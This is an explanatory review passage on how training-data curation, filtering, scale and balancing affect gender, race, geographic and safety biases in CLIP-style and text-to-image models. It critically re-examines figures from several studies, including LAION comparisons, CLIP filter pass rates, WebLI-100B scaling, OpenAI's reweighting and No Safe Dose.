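Models trained on LAION-400M had higher gender skew than those trained on OpenAI's data in three of the four comparisons, but lower race skew in three of the four. The paper's abstract reverses this trade-off, but its introduction matches the table. The trade-off is only a tendency, since there are just four comparisons and each type of skew has one exception.

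Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised gender skew in three of four comparisons and race skew in three of four. Al Sahili and colleagues overstate their own figures when they write that every measure got worse. Greater skew doesn't mean that a model applied a label to more people. On FairFace, both large LAION models applied crime labels to about 3% of portraits, compared with 13% for OpenAI's large model.

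That 3% is far lower than the 77% of Black men in the Chicago photographs whom the same kind of model labelled as criminals. The choice of labels probably explains most of the difference. Al Sahili and colleagues included fourteen neutral descriptions, such as "a photo of a latino woman", which fit a portrait much better than "criminal" does. In the Chicago test, the only harmless description of a person was "human being", which people rarely write in captions. To measure how often a model will give people insulting labels, a developer has to test it with the labels that the product will use.

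### Worst-group accuracy in 194 models

A model can also be biased by making more mistakes about some groups than others. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured this in 194 models from OpenCLIP using worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it gets wrong most often.

In one test, the model classifies celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond men are rare in these photographs, and models that rely on gender misclassify them. The other test, UrbanCars, contains no people. The model classifies cars as urban or country types, and the hardest pictures show, for example, a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light.

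Sarridis and colleagues report that curated datasets improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. This is the gap on UrbanCars between DFNDR-2B, an enhanced version of DFN's data, at 78.7%, and CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they call unfiltered, at 54.1%. They attribute it to curation alone, but the models trained on the two datasets also come from different families. Other pairs in their results have much smaller gaps or the opposite order:

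| Dataset | Selection, as the study describes it | Blond celebrities | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Curated | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Curated | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DataComp-1B | Curated | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Curated | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | Unfiltered | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |

DFN-2B and DataComp-1B were both selected from CommonPool, so comparing them with the full pool is fairer. Models trained on them score only one or two points higher than the full-pool model on UrbanCars, and one and nine points lower on blond celebrities, the test that involves people.

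There is also reason to doubt that CommonCrawl-2.5B is unfiltered. A ViT-L/14 model trained on it reached 77.9% on ImageNet, whereas one trained on all of CommonPool reached 72.3% in the DataComp benchmark. The two models weren't trained identically, but quality filtering usually produces a lead that large.

### What else differs between released models

Two released models rarely differ only in their training data. For example, nearly all the models in these comparisons that were trained on Google's WebLI dataset used the SigLIP objective. If they score differently from models trained on LAION data, the cause could be the dataset or the objective, and statistical adjustment cannot separate two factors that nearly always occur together. Developers also often change batch size, image resolution and length of training at the same time as the data.

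The datasets differ in several ways, including source, date, language, size and filter, so a gap between LAION and MetaCLIP models can't be attributed to any one of these. LAION also used OpenAI's CLIP to select its image-text pairs, so CLIP influenced the LAION models it is compared with.

Chance also makes these comparisons less reliable, because most combinations of model design and data have been trained only once. Sarridis and colleagues list four models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, with UrbanCars scores of 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. The scores differ by almost 30 points and show no steady trend with size. The ranking of datasets can also change with model design. Among base-size models that split images into 16-pixel squares, one trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B beat one trained on DataComp-1B by 70.8% to 61.2%. With 32-pixel squares, the DataComp model scored slightly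 higher, at 70.4% to 69.2%.

Averaging over many models reduces this kind of noise, but not the effect of other differences between models that vary with the dataset. Controlled tests of scale and filtering avoid both problems if researchers also repeat the runs.

### Predicting bias from co-occurrence in LAION-400M

Comparing many words within one model also avoids these problems, because the architecture and training are the same for every word. If models reproduce the associations in their data, the model should link a word to women when that word mostly accompanies pictures of women. Testing this requires gender labels for the people in the whole dataset, which Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

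They still had about 376 million pairs from a 2022 download. Software found the people in the pictures and discarded those too small to judge, leaving about 200 million figures in 108 million images. Classifiers then labelled each figure's apparent gender and race or ethnicity. The gender classifier was right on 90% to 97% of images in three test sets. Race was harder to classify, and the classifier agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Of the figures, 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear.

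Among pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people labelled Black was 51% higher and the share labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, while the share labelled White was 22% lower. This fits with the finding that LAION models classify Black men as criminals more often than White men. These shares can't be used to predict how often the models do so, because the small and large models were trained on the same captions and had very different rates.

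To measure how dataset bias carries over into models, Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, occupations and traits, each with at least 100 appearances in the captions. For "nurse", the calculation would go like this:

1. Find every caption that contains "nurse", and keep those whose pictures show only women or only men.
2. Calculate the share of these pictures that show women. This is the dataset's bias for the word.
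3. Measure how much closer the model places "nurse" to pictures of women than to pictures of men, and divide by the standard deviation, as in an embedding association test. This is the model's bias for the word.

They then fitted a straight line to the points for all the words. The line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in a CLIP model's bias, depending on which pictures of men and women they used in the third step. The figure was highest with pictures from LAION-400M. The other CLIP models they tested, twelve in total, followed the same trend. The link was weaker with a second, smaller list of words that included more general adjectives.

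For each word, they used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures, each showing one person, and counted the women. The same dataset shares explained 64% of the variation for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. The results for race were unclear because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias. The figure measures how well the data predicts which words lean towards women and which towards men, not how much of the bias comes from the data. If a model exaggerated every imbalance in its data by the same factor, co-occurrence would predict its bias perfectly, even though some of that bias came from training. The unexplained part may also come from the data, for example if "nurse" picks up an association from words that often appear near it.

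Errors in the labels could make the link look stronger than it is. The researchers found that their classifier sometimes assigned gender based on clothing when the person was barely visible. If it labels anyone in a nurse's uniform a woman, it will overstate the dataset's bias for "nurse" in the same direction as the bias of a CLIP model with that stereotype. For Stable Diffusion, they labelled the generated people with one of the three models that had helped label their classifier's training data, so the labels for the dataset and the generated images may share some errors.

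This is still the best evidence from released models that contrastive and text-to-image models pick up gender associations from data, because it covers thousands of words rather than a handful of datasets. But it doesn't establish that LAION-400M's captions are responsible. LAION-400M's statistics predicted bias in Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B and used OpenAI's text encoder, about as well as they predicted bias in models trained on LAION-400M. Large web datasets probably contain much the same stereotypes, so the statistics of one can predict the bias of a model trained on another.

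## Experiments on bias: what filters remove and what balancing corrects

A quality filter can change who appears in a dataset, even though it only scores how well captions fit their pictures. To measure this change, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, used OpenAI's CLIP to score 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the top 30%, as DataComp's CLIP filter does. They then calculated a pass rate for each group of people, the share of its pairs that the filter kept. If the filter treated all groups alike, each would have a pass rate of about 30%.

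### Whose pictures and captions a CLIP filter discards

In a sample of 100,000 pictures, Amazon's Rekognition software found about 11,000 with exactly one face, and it labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female. Among the pictures that passed the filter, it labelled 63.9% more faces male than female, so women's share of the faces fell from 41% to 38%. Together with the reported gap of 3.8 percentage points between the pass rates, these figures imply that about 25% of the women's pictures and 29% of the men's passed. A second method, which labelled each face by its closest matches in the Chicago Face Database, gave pass rates of 25% for women and 28% for men.

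The pattern varied with age. Among the youngest people, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often, while above the age of 20 the reverse was true. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter discards a larger share of the groups that are already underrepresented in the data.

Their results for race don't fit that description. Faces labelled Asian passed least often, followed by those labelled White, Latino and Black. White faces made up 66.8% of the sample, yet they passed less often than the much smaller Latino and Black groups. The race labels, which come from CLIP's own vectors, are less reliable than the gender labels. In a test on people of known race, the method labelled only 65% of Latina women correctly.

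Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, twice the average, although women's faces passed less often than men's. Their pass rate is probably high because a caption that says who is in the picture fits it better than one that gives only a product name or a date. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than those with other identity words. The pass rates can't show whether CLIP scores these words low or whether the captions come from websites that describe their pictures badly. The researchers give a similar warning about all their groups.

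The filter may also strengthen stereotypes. Captions with the word "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also contained a word for men, such as "he", than if they contained a word for women. Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often with a word for women. Such a filter would strengthen the association between technology and men in the dataset. But these examples come from lists of the 20 words with the widest gaps in each direction, and some of those gaps will have arisen by chance, perhaps including those for "Texas" and "comfortable" on the men's list.

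The largest differences involve language. English captions made up 35.5% of the pool and passed 48% of the time. Since the filter kept 30% overall, captions in other languages must have passed about 20% of the time, and English must have made up about 57% of what was left. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Websites from Western countries also passed more often, but the gap shrank when the researchers looked only at English captions, so language explains part of it. Hong and colleagues think the finding casts doubt on the multilingual part of LAION-5B, but that inference is weaker because LAION scored those captions with a multilingual version of CLIP.

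### Training on English captions only

Pass rates alone don't show how a filter affects models, because a model might recognise women or Kenyan kitchens equally well with somewhat fewer pictures of them. Pouget and colleagues tested directly how language filtering affects models. They trained the same SigLIP design on three versions of Google's WebLI: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model saw 10 billion examples, and they trained three models on each version to measure how much the scores varied by chance.

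One of the researchers' tests uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 63 countries that also records each household's monthly income. In their geolocation test, they train a simple classifier on the model's image vectors for a few photographs from each country, then measure how often it correctly identifies the country of a new photograph.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
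|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Country of a photograph, 25 examples each (GeoDE) | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Right caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

Models trained only on English data scored higher on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, but lower on tests with pictures from around the world. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would conclude that the English filter was a good idea.

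Adding data in other languages barely helped the models name household objects unless the captions were translated into English, probably because the test's labels are in English. Geolocation doesn't use the text encoder, and on that task the models did much better with worldwide data whether or not the captions were translated. The English-only models' image encoders had therefore learned less about how places differ.

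Accuracy on household objects varied widely with income in all the results. The English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects from households with under $200 a month and 62.4% from those with about $2,000 or more, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Part of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy on richer households, since accuracy fell on pictures from North America and Europe. Most of the gap remained, so the English filter is only one of its causes.

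The researchers recommend training on worldwide data first and English data last. A model trained in this order, with English pairs for the last sixth of its training, scored 70.3% on ImageNet, as good as the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks. Its landmark score was two points higher than with English-only training, but the model lost more than half of the gain that worldwide data had brought.

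The opposite order, with English data first and worldwide data second, works better than their summary suggests. A model that switched to worldwide data for the last sixth of its training reached only 46.2% on landmarks, but one that switched for the last third reached 49.2%, about the same as a model trained on worldwide data throughout. The landmark test has only 1,542 pictures, so small differences between single models mean little. Still, these figures suggest that a model can acquire missing knowledge late in training if the second phase is long enough.

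Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after a quality filter had discarded about 60% of the pairs, and the main results held. They had trained this filter on worldwide data, so it was less likely than OpenAI's CLIP to penalise captions from outside the English-speaking world.

### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

If filters remove rare subjects, a much larger dataset might restore them. Wang and colleagues tested this with WebLI-100B and random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it. Because the samples are random, the three sets differ only in size. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples, which meant about 100 passes through the smallest set and one through the largest. The table gives results for the largest of three model sizes.

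| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Right caption for a picture (COCO) | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Geolocation (Dollar Street) | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Chooses "male" over "female" | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made a significant difference on the cultural diversity tests taken together (p = 0.002), but not on the Western tests (p = 0.9). With the same amount of compute, the middle-sized model's geolocation accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Gains were also larger for languages rare on the web, such as Telugu, than for common ones.

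Geolocation improved much more than object naming, which gained only 1.2 points. A model can learn that a certain kind of roof is typical of a region without getting better at recognising the stove under it. Recognising objects probably matters more to people in that region who use the model.

The last row of the table tests representation bias, a model's general tendency to favor one group's label. The researchers gave each model random ImageNet pictures and the labels "male" and "female". Few ImageNet pictures are about people, so a neutral model would assign each label about half the time. The models assigned "male" 83% to 88% of the time across all three model sizes and datasets, with no consistent trend as the data grew.

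More data didn't reduce association bias either. The researchers showed the largest model portraits of men and women and had it choose between pairs of occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". Its choices for men and women differed about as much with 100 billion image-text pairs in the training data as with 10 billion. This directly supports the argument that scale averages out random errors in captions but preserves any pattern found across the whole web.

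Wang and colleagues report one improvement in fairness, a smaller difference in accuracy between regions and income groups. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs reduced the difference between regions by 0.3 to 1.2 points for all three model sizes. But the difference between income groups on Dollar Street fell by about a point for two sizes and rose slightly for the third.

They also tested quality filtering by training the same model on three sets of 5 billion pairs: English pairs chosen by CLIP, pairs chosen by their own classifier, and a random sample of English pairs. CLIP's selection did best on the Western tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random sample on the other tests, particularly those of cultural diversity. Since CLIP's selection and the random sample were both English and equally large, the filter itself must have removed useful pictures, which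 fits with the uneven pass rates in CommonPool.

Balancing the languages in WebLI-100B, which required no additional data, improved models' performance in the seven rare languages and reduced it only slightly in common ones.

Google had already screened even the "raw" data for harmful images and personal information, so these experiments can't show what a model learns from unscreened web data. They also can't show whether the screening contributed to the preference for "male", as it could have if it removed more pictures of women than of men.

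### How removing sexual images leaves fewer women

*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL-E 2, its text-to-image model released that year. OpenAI found that, for some prompts, a model trained on the filtered data produced more pictures of men than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

OpenAI suggests two explanations. Web pictures show women in sexualised ways more often than men, so even a perfectly accurate filter for sexual images would remove more images of women. The classifier may also be biased, for example if it marks a woman in a swimsuit as sexual more readily than a man in one. Both could be true, but a better classifier would fix only the second problem.

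OpenAI measured the filter's effect by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The filter examined only the pictures, so the captions gave a separate check on what it removed. The count is crude because a caption can describe a woman without using the word.

### Weighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose p(x) is how common a type of picture x is in the unfiltered data, q(x) is how common it is in the filtered data, and ℓ(x) is the model's loss on it. The developer would like the average loss over the unfiltered mix, but can train only on what the filter kept. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives:

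$$\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the filtered data, with each picture weighted by the density ratio p(x)/q(x). This ratio is above 1 for types of picture that the filter made rarer and below 1 for those it made more common.

Nobody can count every type of picture in hundreds of millions, so OpenAI estimated the ratio with a classifier. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered data and trained the classifier to guess which set each came from. An ideal classifier's answer is:

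$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The next example applies OpenAI's two reductions, 14% and 6%, to invented starting shares. Each picture shows a woman, a man or neither.

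| Picture | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Classifier's probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10% | 8.6% | 0.538 | 1.163 | 10% |
| Man | 10% | 9.4% | 0.515 | 1.064 | 10% |
| Neither | 80% | 82.0% | 0.494 | 0.976 | 80% |

Filtering would leave 91 women for every 100 men, and the weights restore the original balance. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in OpenAI's data changed by only about 1%. OpenAI also reports that after further training with the weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed the bias.

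The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. If a filter keeps 95% of all pictures, each kept picture's share of the full set is 0.95 times its share of the filtered set. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would therefore give every kept picture the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could pick up broad features, such as whether a picture shows a woman, without identifying which individual pictures the filter would remove.

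The method can restore only the mix that existed before filtering. If nine in ten pictures of nurses in the unfiltered data show women, the weights are chosen to bring the share back to nine in ten. The method can't recover a type of picture that the filter removed completely, because there are no examples left to weight. Reducing biases that were already in the web data requires a different target mix.

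### The balancing algorithm in *CLIP the Bias*

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) set such a target and trained more than 150 models to test its effect. They define two kinds of bias in a dataset. Representation bias is the difference between a group's actual share and a chosen target. If men appear in 80% of the pictures and the target is 50%, the representation bias is 0.3. Association bias is the difference between two groups in how often a label appears with them. If 22% of women and 2% of men in a dataset are nurses, the association bias is 0.2. With several groups or labels, each bias is the largest of these differences.

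Their algorithm gives every pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. For one group and one occupation, the weights have to meet two conditions:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s-\pi)\right]\right|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s-\pi)\,y\right]\right|\le\epsilon_D$$

Here s is 1 if the picture shows a woman and 0 if it doesn't, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the pair involves a nurse. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and the two ε are small tolerances. The first condition makes the weighted share of women match the target. The second does the same among nurses, and when both hold, knowing that a picture shows a woman barely helps predict whether it shows a nurse.

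An invented set of 100 pictures of people shows what this requires with a target of 50%.

| Picture | Number | Weight | Number kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 9 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other woman | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| Other man | 59 | 0.53 | 31 |

Before balancing, 40% of the people are women, and 22.5% of the women are nurses compared with 1.7% of the men. Afterwards, half are women, and 3.1% of each group are nurses. But balancing removes 36 of the 100 pictures, including eight of the ten nurses. Because the weights can't exceed 1, having only one male nurse limits how many female nurses can stay.

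Real datasets lose less, since many pictures show no people or none of the listed occupations. In WebLI, the researchers could meet their conditions while keeping 90% of the pairs. With many groups and occupations, meeting all the conditions may be impossible, so the algorithm penalises violations instead of forbidding them. It also keeps the weights as close as it can to the overall fraction of pairs kept. It processes pairs one at a time, which makes it practical for datasets with billions of pairs.

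The algorithm needs labels for the people in each picture. The researchers inferred gender and occupation from the image and the caption separately and balanced every combination of the two, so errors in those labels limit how well the data can be balanced.

They also tried a broader version that removes the link between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases, because a model can learn a stereotype indirectly. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, the model may still link pilots to men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

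### What balancing changed in the models

The researchers measured representation bias by comparing the average probabilities that a model gave to "man" and "woman" across 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Balancing brought the two averages closer together, and adding the related things to the list often helped further. Training on more unbalanced data helped little, and Wang and colleagues later found the same at a much larger scale.

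To test association bias, the researchers measured how strongly models linked occupations to pictures of men or women from three datasets. Balancing reduced these links too, but the longer list gave worse results than balancing gender and occupation alone. They think the extra conditions competed with the original ones. A developer who tries to remove every indirect route to a stereotype may therefore reduce the stereotype less.

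These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation Girrbach and colleagues found between LAION-400M's captions and models' biases. The researchers changed how often gender and occupation occurred together, kept the model design and data source the same, and saw the model's bias change. They also trained three models for each setting.

But the bias didn't disappear. In a separate comparison, they trained two SigLIP models for 10 billion examples on quality-filtered WebLI data, which they also balanced for one of the models. They showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest difference, across occupations, between how often each model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

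| Source of the pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split on FairFace was about 65% to 35%. Balancing removed between an eighth and just over a quarter of the worst association. These models used the longer list, which had made association bias worse in the earlier experiments, so a shorter list might have done better. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but has to be combined with other methods.

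Balancing the training data made no significant difference to how accurately the models labelled gender, so it did not reduce bias by making them unable to distinguish men from women.

Two-stage training shows when balancing has to happen. Some models switched from one version of the data to the other after 10% or 90% of training. Representation bias depended mostly on the version that came last, even if it made up only a tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that time came first or last.

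Developers who plan to train on raw data and correct the model afterwards can therefore expect to fix a general preference for "man" fairly easily. A link between women and nursing is much harder to remove that way, and the researchers advise using balanced data from the start. But a model trained on balanced data can regain the general preference for "man" if someone later fine-tunes it on ordinary web data.

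The effect of balancing on accuracy depended on the data and the model design. With lightly filtered data, balancing improved classification and hurt retrieval, and both effects were statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the pairs that balancing drops, which mostly show people. Classification tests such as ImageNet contain few people, so training on more objects helps. Losing pictures of people hurts retrieval because more than 40% of the pictures in the COCO retrieval test contain people.

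In the SigLIP comparison, all six accuracy scores rose slightly. ImageNet accuracy, for example, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures with a correct caption among the model's top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. With one model of each kind, such small gains could be chance, but they make a large loss unlikely. The comparison changed the quality filter, the model design and the length of training at once, so it doesn't show which change eliminated the drop in retrieval accuracy.

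### When a model appears to amplify bias

These experiments used contrastive models. Text-to-image models often seem more biased than their training data. If 65% of the pictures captioned "nurse" show women but a model draws women 93% of the time, the extra 28 percentage points look like bias that the model added. If so, balancing the data would leave much of the bias in place.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women in LAION pictures for various occupations with the share in Stable Diffusion's output, and at first found considerable amplification. Much of it arose because captions often state a person's gender, while the study's prompts didn't. When the study compared the output with captions that were more like the prompts, the amplification shrank drastically.

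Suppose, for example, that 100 pictures have "nurse" in the caption. Thirty of the captions say "male nurse" and go with pictures of men. The other 70 just say "nurse", and 65 of those pictures show women. Women appear in 65% of all the pictures, but in 93% of those whose caption doesn't mention gender. A model that draws women 93% of the time for the prompt "a nurse" has reproduced the proportion in the pictures with matching captions, without amplifying it.

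This means the training data accounts for more of the bias than a simple count suggests, which affects how a developer should balance the data. Adding 35 more pictures captioned "male nurse" would bring the men in this example up to 70, slightly more than the 65 women. But the pictures captioned just "nurse" would be as skewed as before, and the model's output for "a nurse" would probably be as skewed too. The developer would have to balance those pictures separately, or remove the word "male" from some of the other captions.

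Later retraining experiments suggest that captions also affect bias. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) trained text-to-image models on synthetic captions, written by another model in various styles and lengths, and found that changing the captions significantly shifted the biases in the generated pictures. Many developers now replace alt-text with synthetic captions to make their models follow prompts better. This can alter a model's bias even if the pictures stay the same, and an audit that counts only the faces in a dataset would miss it.

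## Experiments on safety: removing unsafe images before training

Removing violent and sexual images from training data should make a text-to-image model less likely to generate them. The benchmarks for quality filters can't measure this effect, but *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff et al., 2026) tested it directly by training the same model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images.

### One model, seven datasets

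The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images from three public collections. Image generators such as FLUX and Midjourney made all the images. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against nine categories such as violence, nudity and self-harm, flagged about 96,000 of them as unsafe, a contamination rate of 1.2%. The researchers removed the flagged images to get a rate of 0%, and added copies of them to get rates of 5% and 9.6%. They also took random samples to make smaller datasets.

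They trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on each dataset, using the same settings and number of training steps. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content. They then used LlavaGuard to assess whether the pictures were safe.

| Images in the dataset | Contamination rate | Unsafe images, counting copies | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Unsafe rate, harmless prompts | Unsafe rate, unsafe prompts |
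|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

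In the four largest datasets, the unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 26.4%, but most of the rise came early. Going from 0% to 1.2% contamination added 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted this curve to the results, where p is the contamination rate and q is the unsafe rate, both in percent:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\times\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

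On the curve, the unsafe rate is 21.9% for the original data. Removing half of the unsafe images lowers it to 19.9%, and removing the rest lowers it to 16.6%. A filter that misses half of the unsafe images would therefore achieve less than half of the full reduction.

A close fit is unsurprising, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the experiment tested only four contamination rates. But a model trained later, at 0.6% contamination, supports the curve's shape. On a smaller set of prompts, its unsafe rate was 18.4%, compared with 20.0% for the model trained on the original data and 15.6% for the model trained on the fully filtered data.

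To measure how much chance affects these figures, the researchers trained five models at 0% contamination and five at 1.2%, and had each generate five sets of pictures. The unsafe rate averaged 17.7% at 0% contamination and 21.8% at 1.2%. Their table probably contains a copying error, since at both contamination rates the first row holds the same five numbers as the first column. Without that row and column, the averages are 17.9% and 21.7%, so the benefit of filtering remains. Single results at 0% still range from 13.5% to 20.1%, so a gap of a point or two between single models could easily be due to chance.

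Several of the researchers helped develop LlavaGuard, and they used it both to filter the training data and to judge the output images. They therefore also checked them with three other classifiers. Two gave much lower unsafe rates, but all three ranked the 0%, 1.2% and 5% models in the same order.

The first author works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing power. The company releases image generators that anyone can download, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge filtering and other safeguards. The team has released its models, pictures and labels to other researchers, who can check the results.

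### The share of unsafe images and their number

Adding unsafe images to a dataset raises both their number and their share, so the researchers used the smaller datasets to separate the two effects. The original dataset and one of the 1-million-image datasets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, which make up 1.2% of the original and 9.6% of the smaller one. The unsafe rate was 20.6% for the original and 26.2% for the smaller one. When the researchers kept the share at 1.2% and cut the number from 96,000 to 12,100, the unsafe rate rose only slightly, from 20.6% to 21.5%.

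These results suggest that a model can learn more about violence from additional violent pictures after the first few thousand, at least in datasets of up to 8 million images. LAION-5B is more than 700 times larger, and nobody has run the same experiment at that size.

Each model trained on 25.6 million examples, counting repeats, so a model with a higher share of unsafe images also trained on more of them in total, about 310,000 at 1.2% contamination and about 2.5 million at 9.6%. To test whether the total matters more than the share, the researchers trained the model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long, which also brought its total to about 310,000. Its unsafe rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% during the extra training, slightly below the 20.0% of the model at 1.2%. This suggests that the share matters more than the total, but the difference is small and comes from one training run.

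At 100,000 images, the unsafe rate was higher than expected from the share alone. This model's pictures were also less varied, so the dataset may have been too small to train a good model.

### The benefit on harmless and unsafe prompts

On harmless prompts, 0.5% to 1.5% of the pictures were unsafe, and the rate didn't depend on contamination. The highest and lowest rates both came from models trained at 9.6% contamination. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that ordinary users won't notice contamination and that it matters only when someone asks for unsafe content.

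That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. With 1,000 harmless prompts per model, the rates come from 5 to 15 unsafe pictures, too few to detect a small effect. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean a million more unsafe pictures for every billion generated. The synthetic data also probably has more accurate captions than web data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on pairs like those that link "desi" with pornography in LAION-400M might generate pornography for a harmless prompt.

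Friedrich and colleagues took many of their unsafe prompts from sites such as Civitai, where people share image generators and the pictures they make with them. Specialists therefore didn't invent all of the prompts to trick a model, and the results matter for some real users. However, the test has a far higher proportion of unsafe prompts than a typical service would receive.

The researchers write that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from unsafe prompts, because the unsafe rate falls from 28.2% to 18.3%. But the 28.2% comes from a dataset to which they had added copies of unsafe images until contamination reached 5%. Compared with the original data, filtering lowers the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. Most developers should expect a reduction closer to a fifth, because web data tends to be less than 5% unsafe. LlavaGuard flagged 0.94% of 1.5 million web images that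 the team took from existing collections, and LAION's classifier marked about 3% of LAION-5B.

Friedrich and colleagues also describe a 17-fold amplification, from 1.2% unsafe images in the dataset to 20.6% unsafe output. This comparison is misleading because nine in ten of the test prompts call for unsafe content, and the model trained without any flagged images still produced 16.6% unsafe output.

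Filtering had almost no effect on measured picture quality. The researchers generated 30,000 pictures per model from ordinary captions and compared them with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of pictures are more alike. The FID was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. The CLIP score was 0.261 with filtering and 0.260 without, and scores from a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer were also similar.

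Removing 1.2% of a dataset was unlikely to change such averages much, and damage to particular subjects might not show up in them. If a filter removed most pictures of surgery, for example, a model might draw operating theatres badly while its FID stayed the same.

### Differences between nudity, weapons and hate

Filtering worked much better for some categories than for others. The table shows the share of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe in each category.

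| Category | Share of the original unsafe images | Output at 0% contamination | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
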